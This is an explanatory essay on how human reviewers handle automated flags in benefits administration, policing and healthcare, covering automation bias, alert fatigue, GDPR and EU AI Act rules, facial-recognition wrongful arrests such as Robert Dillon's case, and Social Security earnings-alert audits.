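A review can severely harm a claimant, however the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) selects the claim. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts. One review of her claim lasted from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for almost £2,000. The distress led her to attempt suicide, and her doctor warned the department about the risk. The department began another review less than three months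 later, although it is supposed to wait at least six, and has since apologised.

American states are applying similar software to food assistance. Much of what is known about it comes from Rebecca Plevin's article for the investigative outlet Proof News, which Blake summarises. Michigan's system combines AI with fixed rules to check cases for mistakes before the state approves them. In three months it did 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per review. The state has not disclosed how often the system flags a case with no errors. That rate matters for the cost test because a new applicant may be waiting for money to buy food while a worker resolves the flag.

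Nevada's software gives potential SNAP errors a risk score, so workers can check the most likely mistakes first. Its supplier, SAS, says workers found $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months, and the state says nobody wrongly lost benefits or had them delayed. West Virginia expects the same product to be fully running by early 2027, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce errors. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems untested.

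Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that the software assists caseworkers and does not replace them. Michigan has a particular reason to emphasise this, because its earlier MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years. The state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found no fraud in 93% of them. MiDAS made many of its findings with no person involved, so it is not a fair guide to how a flag-only system will perform. The financial incentive is a better reason for concern, because the main federal error rate, which determines whether a state has to pay part of the benefits, does not count eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away. A caseworker who refuses a flagged family by mistake does not make that rate worse.

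### What the law counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law authorises. An agency that can point to a human decision-maker would seem to be outside the rule.

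The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted SCHUFA to explain and delete her data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. If the Court had accepted this, people would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender usually doesn't know how the company calculated the score and the company would say it had decided nothing.

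This is close to the difference test, because it depends on how far the score determines what the human does. The Court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on the score. The ruling concerned two separate companies, but its reasoning should also apply when one department of an agency scores people and another acts on the scores. Suspending a family's income almost certainly affects them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but it is less clear whether selecting someone for an investigation does.

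British agencies follow different rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including those that only perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment. However, the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate matters such as someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A model that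 scores claimants for fraud does this, so it doesn't qualify even if its flags only prepare for an assessment. The exemption is more likely to apply to software that sorts incoming documents.

Banks are in an easier position, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits.

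### The agencies' case

Agencies can argue that without flags they would have to check everyone or accept the losses, which is a better argument than saying that a person decides every claim. HMRC compared its scheme with asking all families to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time, and the 23,794 claimants it suspended were about 0.3% of the families receiving child benefit. It estimates that the enquiries saved £60 million. Staff also corrected most of the mistakes. They restored payment to 59% of the people the travel data had flagged, so human review clearly affected the final outcome.

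But it made that difference only after the families had lost the money, and only for those who managed to respond. Restoring the payments did not undo the harm done in the meantime, and by April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. The scheme could have kept nearly all its advantages under the later rule of asking first and suspending payments only if no answer came, though this would have meant some extra weeks of payments to people who had moved abroad.

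The DWP's checks on benefit advances do better on the cost test, because the delay is short, and perhaps on the difference test, because the employee doesn't see the score. In a letter to MPs, the DWP said that over three years its staff had rejected about 7,000 requests the model had identified as high-risk, saving less than £5 million. Working out how often staff disagreed with the model would also require the number of flagged requests they approved.

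## Automation bias: accepting wrong flags

A reviewer protects people from wrong flags only by rejecting them, and automation bias is one reason reviewers fail to do so. It means following a machine's output, or its silence, when available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. Researchers first described it in aircraft cockpits. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) quotes the definition that most researchers still use, which the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote in 1996. Under that definition, people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the alert instead of looking for themselves.

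Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong flag, for example when a bank analyst blocks an account although a payslip in the file explains the deposit. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. A moderator might remove the one post in a thread that the software flagged and scroll past a worse threat just below it. An omission error requires a person who could have seen the problem. If a threatening post scores below the threshold and nobody opens it, the system has missed a case without any bias on a reviewer's part.

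Later researchers tied omission errors to software that raises alerts and commission errors to software that recommends actions. A flag is formally only an alert, so by this distinction reviewers of flags should mostly make omission errors. But a reviewer can easily read a fraud flag as advice to refuse the money, which makes both errors possible.

### Complacency, reasonable trust and lack of time

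Complacency is a failure to monitor. A complacent analyst never opens the file, while one with automation bias may open it, see the payslip and still block the account, assuming the software detected something they missed. Researchers disagree about whether the two are separate. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of recent experiments, uses the terms interchangeably. The difference matters to an employer because making analysts open every file would help only with complacency.

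Trusting an accurate system is not a bias. Suppose a reviewer working alone judges 85% of cases correctly and the system judges 95% correctly. If the reviewer cannot tell which cases the system gets wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time, even though the reviewer will then repeat all of its mistakes. The definition of automation bias therefore requires available evidence that the system is wrong.

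This defence rarely works when the flagged problem is uncommon. In the invented bank described earlier, only 8% of the flags were right, so an analyst who trusted them all would be wrong about the other 92%. It was more reasonable to trust that an unflagged payment was legitimate, because only about one in 10,000 of those was a fraud. People who make omission errors have often learned, correctly, that an unflagged case is probably fine.

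Agreement caused by lack of time is hard to distinguish from automation bias. A reviewer who has two minutes for a file that takes ten to check will agree with most flags, whatever they think of the software. Reviewers may also accept flags because they lack the evidence to check them. The HMRC staff who suspended child benefit without payroll records mostly weren't showing automation bias as defined here.

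Researchers also count workload among the causes of automation bias. According to Kazim and Tomlinson, people under a heavy mental load may rely on a system too much even when they don't particularly trust it. A single task can have this effect if the output is hard to verify. Some evidence suggests that too little work has a similar effect, because people stop making an effort. An organisation could test whether workload is the reason by giving some reviewers more time with the same files and checking whether they still approve the wrong flags.

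### The flight simulator experiment

The best-known early experiment appears in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Students did a simulated flight task in which they kept a marker on target while watching a set of gauges and responding to certain readings. Some also had a computerised aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. At certain points the aid failed to announce an event, and at others it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted.

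Students without the aid responded to about 97% of the events the aid was set to miss, compared with about 59% for students with it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on their screen.

The omission result is stronger, because both groups faced the same events with the same gauges and differed only in having the aid. The 65% figure has no such comparison, since students without the aid received no instructions that they could follow or disobey. The participants were also not pilots, and they were doing several tasks at once. Still, the set-up is close to that of a reviewer with a flag and a case file, because the file contains the answer but the reviewer can rely on the flag instead of reading it.

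### Thirty-five later studies

Romeo and Conti collected 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Eleven were in healthcare, where researchers can compare a decision with a known diagnosis. In one of these, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

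Experience is the most consistent protection against automation bias in the review. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely to accept a grade that was too high, but errors of omission were about equally common at every level of experience. A study of visual search by Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing a target the software had missed than dismissing a false alarm. Experienced staff may therefore be better than beginners at clearing innocent people whom the software flags, but no better at spotting what it overlooks.

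Knowing more about AI does not always make people better at judging its advice. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people to classify aircraft with AI advice. Those who knew least about AI tended to reject the advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew most judged it best. In a hiring study, Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked more carefully after a warning that the system could be wrong, but stressing their responsibility for the decision made no significant difference.

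The review offers little evidence that reviewers catch more mistakes when the software explains its output. In one study, radiologists saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of a scan that influenced the AI. The heatmaps helped when the AI was right but tended to produce overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists looked at the coloured areas and neglected the rest. The overall differences between the groups were not significant. Elsewhere, complicated explanations added to people's mental load, and very simple ones misled them. Naiseh and colleagues tried several explanation formats with clinicians screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and none made them much better at noticing wrong advice.

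Vasconcelos and colleagues found an exception in a maze-solving task with 731 participants, where explanations reduced overreliance when using them was worth the effort. This suggests that explanations will help when people can readily use them to check a flag. For example, a bank analyst who reads that a customer made four cash deposits in one hour can check the account, but reading that the account's age contributed 30% of the score gives the analyst nothing to check and may only make them more confident.

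The review can't establish how common automation bias is. Romeo and Conti searched for experiments about overreliance, so they missed studies in which the subject never came up, and they excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work. The usual measure also overstates automation bias. Most of the experiments count how often people agree with wrong advice, but people make some of the same mistakes without advice. If reviewers confirm 60% of wrong flags, but would have reached the same wrong conclusion on 25% of the wrongly flagged cases unaided, the flags account for only 35 of the 60 percentage points.

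Even those 35 points would show only that advice influences people. To show that a machine's advice influences people more than a person's advice does, an experiment needs a second group that receives the same wrong advice from a person.

### The same wrong score with two labels

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of this kind. The researchers gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score. They told some experts that a human had given the score and others that an AI had. The score was either too harsh or too lenient, independently of the label. The experts could then revise the score, and the researchers measured how far the revised score was from an objective rating of the work.

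When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected scores were 22% further from the right mark under the AI label. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. For example, if experts who corrected a harsh score labelled as a human's ended up 10 points from the right mark, those who corrected the same score labelled as an AI's would end up about 12 points away. This effect is modest, and it adds to whatever influence the wrong score had under either label.

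The experts who saw a harsh AI score also thought the AI was more capable and more responsible for the result, and Goulas and colleagues estimate that these beliefs explain over half of the effect. This estimate is less certain than the main result, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but could not do the same with the beliefs.

A harsh score is the closer match to a fraud flag, since both count against the person. If the result carries over, reviewers will be slowest to correct the machine when its mistake harms an innocent person. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an expert can adjust a score partway, while a reviewer has to either pay or refuse.

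### Studies that found no special deference

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021, with 2,854 participants, and found that participants deferred no more to algorithms than to people. Participants played members of a school board who had to decide about renewing teachers' contracts. For each teacher, they read a personnel officer's evaluation and a number predicting future performance. Half believed an algorithm had produced the number, and the others believed a human expert had.

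In the first two studies, participants were about equally likely to follow the number whether or not it came from an algorithm. In the third, the 1,345 participants were civil servants, and they were less likely to follow the number if it came from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits affair, which the Dutch news had covered heavily shortly before. They also suggest that people in the earlier studies had little experience of algorithms in this kind of work, unlike pilots, who use reliable automation every day and learn to depend on it.

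These studies measured only whether the word "algorithm" makes advice more persuasive. They could not measure how often people accept a wrong answer, because the invented teachers had no correct outcome, so the results contradict the flight simulator experiment less directly than they may seem to. They do conflict with Goulas and colleagues on whether the word makes advice more persuasive. The later experiment may have found an effect because its participants had come to think better of AI, or because grading has an accepted standard that a machine might plausibly meet. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

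Two more of the 35 studies did not find automation bias. Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, with a computer recommendation that agreed or disagreed with the officer's own judgement. Officers tended to accept the recommendations that matched what they already thought. Bashkirova and Krpan found much the same among mental health practitioners. This is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits an existing belief. It would lead an officer to keep a correct judgement when the computer disagrees, whereas automation bias would lead the officer to give it up.

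Romeo and Conti reply that people's stated opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they use it. In one study, radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it anyway. A better reason for caution is that reviewers seldom have an opinion about a case before it is flagged. A benefits officer first hears of a claimant when the file arrives marked as suspicious, so the flag creates the officer's first impression, which confirmation bias then reinforces. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues on judging a defendant's guilt, people who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

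Deference is not inevitable outside the laboratory either, since call screeners in Allegheny County often resisted scores that a software fault had made wrong.

### Selective adherence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed that people give advice more weight when it fits a stereotype they hold, which they call selective adherence. In their second study, with 904 participants, they tested this by changing only the teachers' names. One group saw three teachers with traditionally Dutch names, while for the other group the teacher with the lowest predicted performance had a Moroccan name. Participants were significantly more likely to act on the low prediction when it was for the teacher with the Moroccan name.

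They did so whether the number came from an algorithm or a human expert, so selective adherence is not specific to advice from machines. The civil servants in the third study did not show it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the benefits affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the effect still appeared in only one of two tests.

Kazim and Tomlinson describe Alex Albright's research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges receive a risk score with a recommended bail condition. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose harsher conditions on black defendants than on similar white defendants. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties were generally more likely to follow the recommendations. The rest arose because individual judges treated moderate-risk black and white defendants differently.

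If reviewers of flags behave like this, they could introduce a bias that the software doesn't have, and an agency that checked only its model for bias would miss it. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 claimants from each of two ethnic groups, and reviewers clear 60 from one group and 40 from the other. The wrong flags were split equally, but after review, 40 innocent people in the first group and 60 in the second would lose their money.

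### Why a face search returns somebody

Police facial recognition provides the clearest accounts of how acting on a wrong flag can harm someone. In most of the American cases, police ran a search after the crime rather than using live cameras. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, usually from a security camera, and the software converts the face into a string of numbers called a template. It compares this template with those of stored photographs, scores each pair for similarity and returns a list of the closest matches.

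Unless the operator sets a minimum score, a face search returns the closest faces in the database whether or not the suspect is there. If the suspect isn't there, everyone on the list is innocent. A minimum score helps less as the database grows. If a stranger's photograph reaches a given score with probability *p*, a database of *N* photographs will contain about *N* × *p* strangers who reach it. The Florida system known as FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If one stranger in a million looked similar enough, a search would return about 39 of them. Even if the suspect were certainly in the database too, each person on the list would have only about a one in 40 chance of being the right one, before considering any other evidence.

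A similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by a Florida man named Robert Dillon, makes this point about the "93% match" that led to his arrest. Converting such a score into a probability requires knowing how many strangers would score as high and how likely the suspect was to be in the database.

Many police forces treat a facial recognition match only as an investigative lead. The policy in Jacksonville Beach, whose police arranged Dillon's arrest, calls FACES results "strictly investigative leads" and requires officers to make their own identification. Such rules are meant to make officers find evidence that does not depend on the face, such as a phone's location or a payment record. According to the complaint, however, the policy did not specify what evidence an officer needed before asking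 for a warrant.

Officers often turn to a witness instead, but that check is much weaker than it looks. When the software picks an innocent person, it does so because that person resembles the culprit. An officer then puts the person's photograph among five others, chosen because they look like that person. The innocent person will probably still look the most like the culprit, so the witness is likely to choose them. The match and the witness's choice are not independent evidence, because both rest on the same resemblance. According to the complaint, there are 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, and in more than half a witness picked the wrong person from such a set of photographs.

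Having an officer compare the two faces isn't a strong check either. The complaint cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated tasks.

### Evidence that officers left out

In November 2023, a man in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him. Dillon is a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The following account is Dillon's side of the case, which no court has yet decided.

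An officer photographed the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was turned and partly in shadow. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate force, ran the pictures through a face search and reported a 93% match to Dillon. The investigating officer called Dillon, who said he had never been to the town and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced. He later had a colleague show six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been busy that night and had not seen everything that happened. She picked Dillon and said she was completely sure.

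When the officer asked for a warrant in July 2024, he had a good deal of evidence against the match. The manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. A search of licence plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the crime, the day before or the day after. The warrant application included the 93% but left out both facts, along with Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the poor quality of the picture. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024, and Dillon spent a night in jail and months under prosecution before the state dropped the charges. Hipos and Yu (2026) reported on his lawsuit for ABC News in *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology*.

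If these allegations are true, the officer's belief in the match fits the definition of automation bias unusually well, because he had ordered some of the contrary evidence himself. Dillon's lawyers allege that he knowingly or recklessly left the facts out when seeking the warrant. Automation bias could explain that omission only if he had stopped regarding those facts as important, not if he decided to keep evidence he knew about from a judge.

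Two further Jacksonville cases, both involving the Sheriff's Office, became public in 2026. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reports that Jalil Richardson, who lives in Charlotte, North Carolina, was extradited to Florida over a stolen car and spent nearly three months in jail. Common Dreams reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he produced time sheets showing he was at work in North Carolina when the car was stolen. His employer could have supplied the same records before the arrest. The Sheriff's Office responded that facial recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox", but the ACLU lists his case among those in which police relied on a photo lineup built around the match.

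The other man, whom reporters call Nick, is the subject of *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). Deputies wrongly arrested him for soliciting a child online, which cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) found that the lead deputy had relied on the face match instead of investigating fully. She had not acted dishonestly, and the prosecutors' office kept her off its list of officers with doubtful credibility, saying the list is generally not for mistakes.

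In the trade press report *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames officers for treating possible matches as grounds for arrest. Earlier cases fit that description. In 2019 police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, who could prove he had been miles from the crime. In 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited.

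### Matches that nobody counts

Fifteen wrongful arrests show that officers sometimes act on a wrong match despite available evidence against it. Estimating how often they do so would require knowing how many wrong matches officers received, including the ones they dismissed, and newspapers don't report those. At least 196 agencies had access to FACES alone in 2022. Fifteen arrests would be an alarming record if American police had received 100 wrong matches in all, but would suggest that officers nearly always notice the error if they had received 100,000.

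The true number of wrongful arrests is also probably higher than 15. Parks and Richardson could show where they had been. Someone who was at home alone, lived near the scene and had a criminal record would find it harder to prove a mistake, and might plead guilty to a lesser charge. Police arrested people on mistaken identifications long before they had software, and the cases don't show what the same officers would have done with a wrong tip from a member of the public.

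Live facial recognition is easier to study, because an observer can stand beside the officers and count their decisions. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex did this at six of the London police's trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Of the 42 alerts they analysed, officers judged 16 not credible and decided to act on the other 26, but lost four of the people in the crowd. Of the 22 people officers stopped, eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not.

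The officers rejected more than a third of the software's alerts, which raised the share of correct ones from 19% of all alerts to 36% of stops. But if all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, as seems likely, officers still acted on 14 of 30 wrong alerts, or nearly half. Fussey and Murray thought officers tended to presume that an alert called for a stop.

Some of those stops were probably reasonable. An officer who sees a fair resemblance and asks for identification is gathering evidence. An innocent person can usually settle the matter in a few minutes, which Dillon could not do over the telephone. The numbers are also small, and face recognition software has improved since 2019. A newer trial would need to record the alerts that officers dismiss as carefully as those that lead to an arrest.

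## Alert fatigue: ignoring correct flags

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct flag. One cause is alert fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention to flags after seeing many that were wrong or unimportant. A bank analyst who has closed 40 harmless alerts since the morning may close the 41st after a glance at the customer's name, even though the fraud is real.

Some reviewers ignore flags not from fatigue but because they have seen the software make a mistake and no longer trust it. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) paid people for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and let them choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.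 Unlike a fatigued analyst, who may skim flags despite trusting the software, an averse one may read a flag closely before rejecting it.

Alert fatigue can't explain why cases in a backlog go unchecked, since nobody has had time to look at them. Disability Scoop's *SSI May Have Overpaid $380 Million To Beneficiaries* describes an extreme example from Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the American benefit for elderly, blind and disabled people with little money. Auditors estimated that the Social Security Administration had gone more than ten years without checking the eligibility of about 1.1 million recipients, because of budget problems.

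An organisation needs to know whether its problem is a backlog or fatigue. Extra staff would clear a backlog, but would do little about fatigue if each reviewer still saw the same share of wrong flags. Records of when reviewers open and close each file give some indication. A flag left unopened for a year suggests a backlog, and one closed four seconds after it was opened suggests fatigue or a rush.

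### The cry-wolf effect

People respond less to an alarm that is often false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so those whose alarms were real a quarter of the time answered about a quarter of them.

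Answering alarms only as often as they are right is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are real, someone who answers a random quarter of them misses three-quarters of the real ones. In the invented bank, where 8% of flags were right, an analyst who did this would investigate about one flag in 12 and find about one in 12 of the flagged frauds.

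Joachim Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001) distinguishes two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. In principle, wrong flags should reduce compliance and missed cases should reduce reliance. An analyst can therefore ignore most alerts and still assume that unflagged accounts are fine, which combines alert fatigue with the omission errors of automation bias.

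Compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (trusting an automated aid when it is silent) are not fully independent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), people did a tracking task while the aid monitored a system for faults. An aid that missed faults reduced only reliance, but one that gave false alarms reduced both.

False alarms don't always lead people to ignore correct flags. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at five American air traffic control centres, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored real ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers watch the aircraft themselves and had often changed a flight's course before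 the warning came, but most reviewers of flags have no such independent view.

### Rare targets

People also overlook things because they seldom find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent objects in pictures resembling airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Participants who rarely found a tool stopped searching sooner.

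Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that participants may have seen the tool and pressed the wrong key out of habit. When Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group then found that with harder pictures, the effect remained even when participants could correct their answers.

Alert fatigue also occurs in hospitals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into radiologists' everyday work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% in a test session where half of the images showed cancer.

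Real cases are more common among flags than among all cases, but at the invented bank they still make up 8% of flags, which is in the range where Wolfe's participants missed about one tool in six. Reading a case file differs from searching a picture, so the miss rates may not carry over, but an analyst who expects to find nothing could well stop reading early in the same way.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

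The best-measured example of people ignoring flags comes from medicine. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and shows a warning if it finds a conflict. The doctor can override the warning by going ahead with the order. Poly and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that expert assessors judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

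The type of alert explains much of that range. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2018), Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 73% of warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the types of alert they assessed, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the share was 98% for duplicate drugs, 97% for allergies and only 2% for warnings that a drug was unsuitable for the patient's kidneys. A doctor who overrode every alert would nearly always be right about duplicates and allergies, but would also dismiss kidney warnings that were nearly always correct.

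A small share of inappropriate overrides can account for much of the harm. *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (Wong et al., 2018) classified 82% of 2,448 overrides as appropriate. There were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. At those rates, the inappropriate 18% accounted for more than half of the actual or potential injuries.

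*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) compared possible causes of alert fatigue among 112 primary care clinicians. The clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, especially when the alerts repeated earlier ones about the same patient. A heavier workload had no effect by itself, and responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. "Fatigue" may therefore be a misleading name, since the clinicians seem to have ignored alerts more because they judged them to contain nothing new than because they were exhausted.

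### The Social Security earnings alerts

SSI payments shrink as a recipient's income rises, so recipients have to report their earnings every month. Software compares their reports with tax and state wage records and raises an alert if the records show higher earnings. An employee must then contact the recipient, check the wages and correct the payment.

Bureaucracy Times' *The $664 Million SSA Chose Not to Collect* (2026) describes a September 2026 audit of these alerts by the agency's inspector general. The auditors sampled 100 of the 417,291 recipients who had an alert pending in September 2024. Staff had fully resolved the alerts for only 20. For another 63, staff had either not started or not finished the review, and the alerts had been pending for two years on average. For the remaining 17, staff had closed the alert without recording all the earnings. The auditors estimated that the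 agency had wrongly paid about $1 billion as a result and can no longer recover about $664 million of it.

The money becomes unrecoverable because of a time limit. SSA OIG's *The Social Security Administration's Development of Earnings Alerts for Supplemental Security Income* (2012), an earlier audit, gives an example. A recipient doesn't report wages for 2008 and is overpaid $500 a month, and the software raises an alert in September 2009. If an employee starts work on the alert within six months, the agency can reclaim the full $6,000. If the employee starts after a year, the agency can reclaim $1,500, and after two years it can reclaim nothing, unless the recipient was dishonest or otherwise at fault.

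Neither the 2026 auditors nor the agency's own experts could explain why staff had left the alerts. Earlier audits make the cry-wolf effect an unlikely explanation. In 2012 the auditors examined 250 alerts that had been pending for at least 17 months and found overpayments in 182 of them, or 73%. Bank alerts are correct far less often. The sample left out alerts that staff had cleared sooner, so it doesn't give the precision of all the alerts, but employees who ignored the sampled ones were mostly ignoring correct flags. Forty-six of the 250 were a waste of time because they concerned earnings too low to change the payment.

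The evidence for workload and scheduling is better. Until 2013 the agency told staff to complete 55% to 60% of each year's reviews in the first half of the financial year, although 69% of the alerts in 2012 were available by then and the six-month limit was running. It then dropped this target, but the problem continued, so scheduling can't be the whole explanation. The agency also seems short of staff time elsewhere. According to 401(k) Specialist's *Report Estimates $1.1 Billion in Improper Social Security Payments*, unfinished work other than SSI alerts at the agency's processing centres grew by 44% between 2018 and 2023.

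Procedure was also at fault. In one case from the 2026 audit, an employee made two appointments in 2019 with the father of a child on SSI. The father missed both, and nobody went back to the file until 2026, when the agency could reclaim only about half of the money. The 2012 auditors found employees who had verified someone's wages in one computer system but never sent them to the system that records the debt. A 2015 SSA OIG audit found that this was still happening. In another audit, SSA OIG reported that staff sometimes completed a different review of the same person and left the earnings alert pending, which lack of time to open the file can't explain.

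Workload and poor procedure are therefore more likely causes than fatigue, though nobody has published how often staff opened an alert and dismissed it. The agency has agreed to find out why staff don't pursue the alerts. Its chief risk officer says some of the sampled cases were not yet due for review.

Ignoring alerts can also harm recipients. The audit that found alerts left pending after other reviews covered people who appeared to have reported too much income, and the agency had underpaid 57 of the people sampled. People it overpays may have to repay money they have already spent, possibly two years' worth or more.

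### Reports of child abuse material

American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes them to the police. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies. It marked more than 4.5 million as "informational", meaning they contained too little for the police to act on or showed images that had already gone viral. It identified about 53,000, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

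NCMEC uses software to recognise images that staff have already labelled, so analysts can concentrate on new ones. But NCMEC still makes every report available to law enforcement, including informational ones. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) describes testimony by Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's exploited children division. McNulty wrote to Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with law enforcement. Meta kept reporting the same memes, and when a criminal hacked an account, it named only the original owner in its reports. At the time, about two-thirds of the specialist police units for internet crimes against children declined Meta's tips.

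This resembles the cry-wolf effect, except that whole units openly decided to refuse the tips. That may have been a sensible use of their time, but they would have refused correct tips along with useless ones. Nobody has published how many of the refused tips concerned a child who needed help.

In 2026 the complaints extended to AI. Amazon AI Services had sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. None identified an offender or a victim, so the police had nobody to look for. In April, Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into Amazon, Meta and six other companies (The Record, *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants for failures to adequately report*). Meta had sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, many of them allegedly too flawed for investigators to use. TikTok allegedly kept reporting incidents unrelated to child exploitation.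 According to The Washington Times (2026), some companies had flooded investigators with "innocuous" images.

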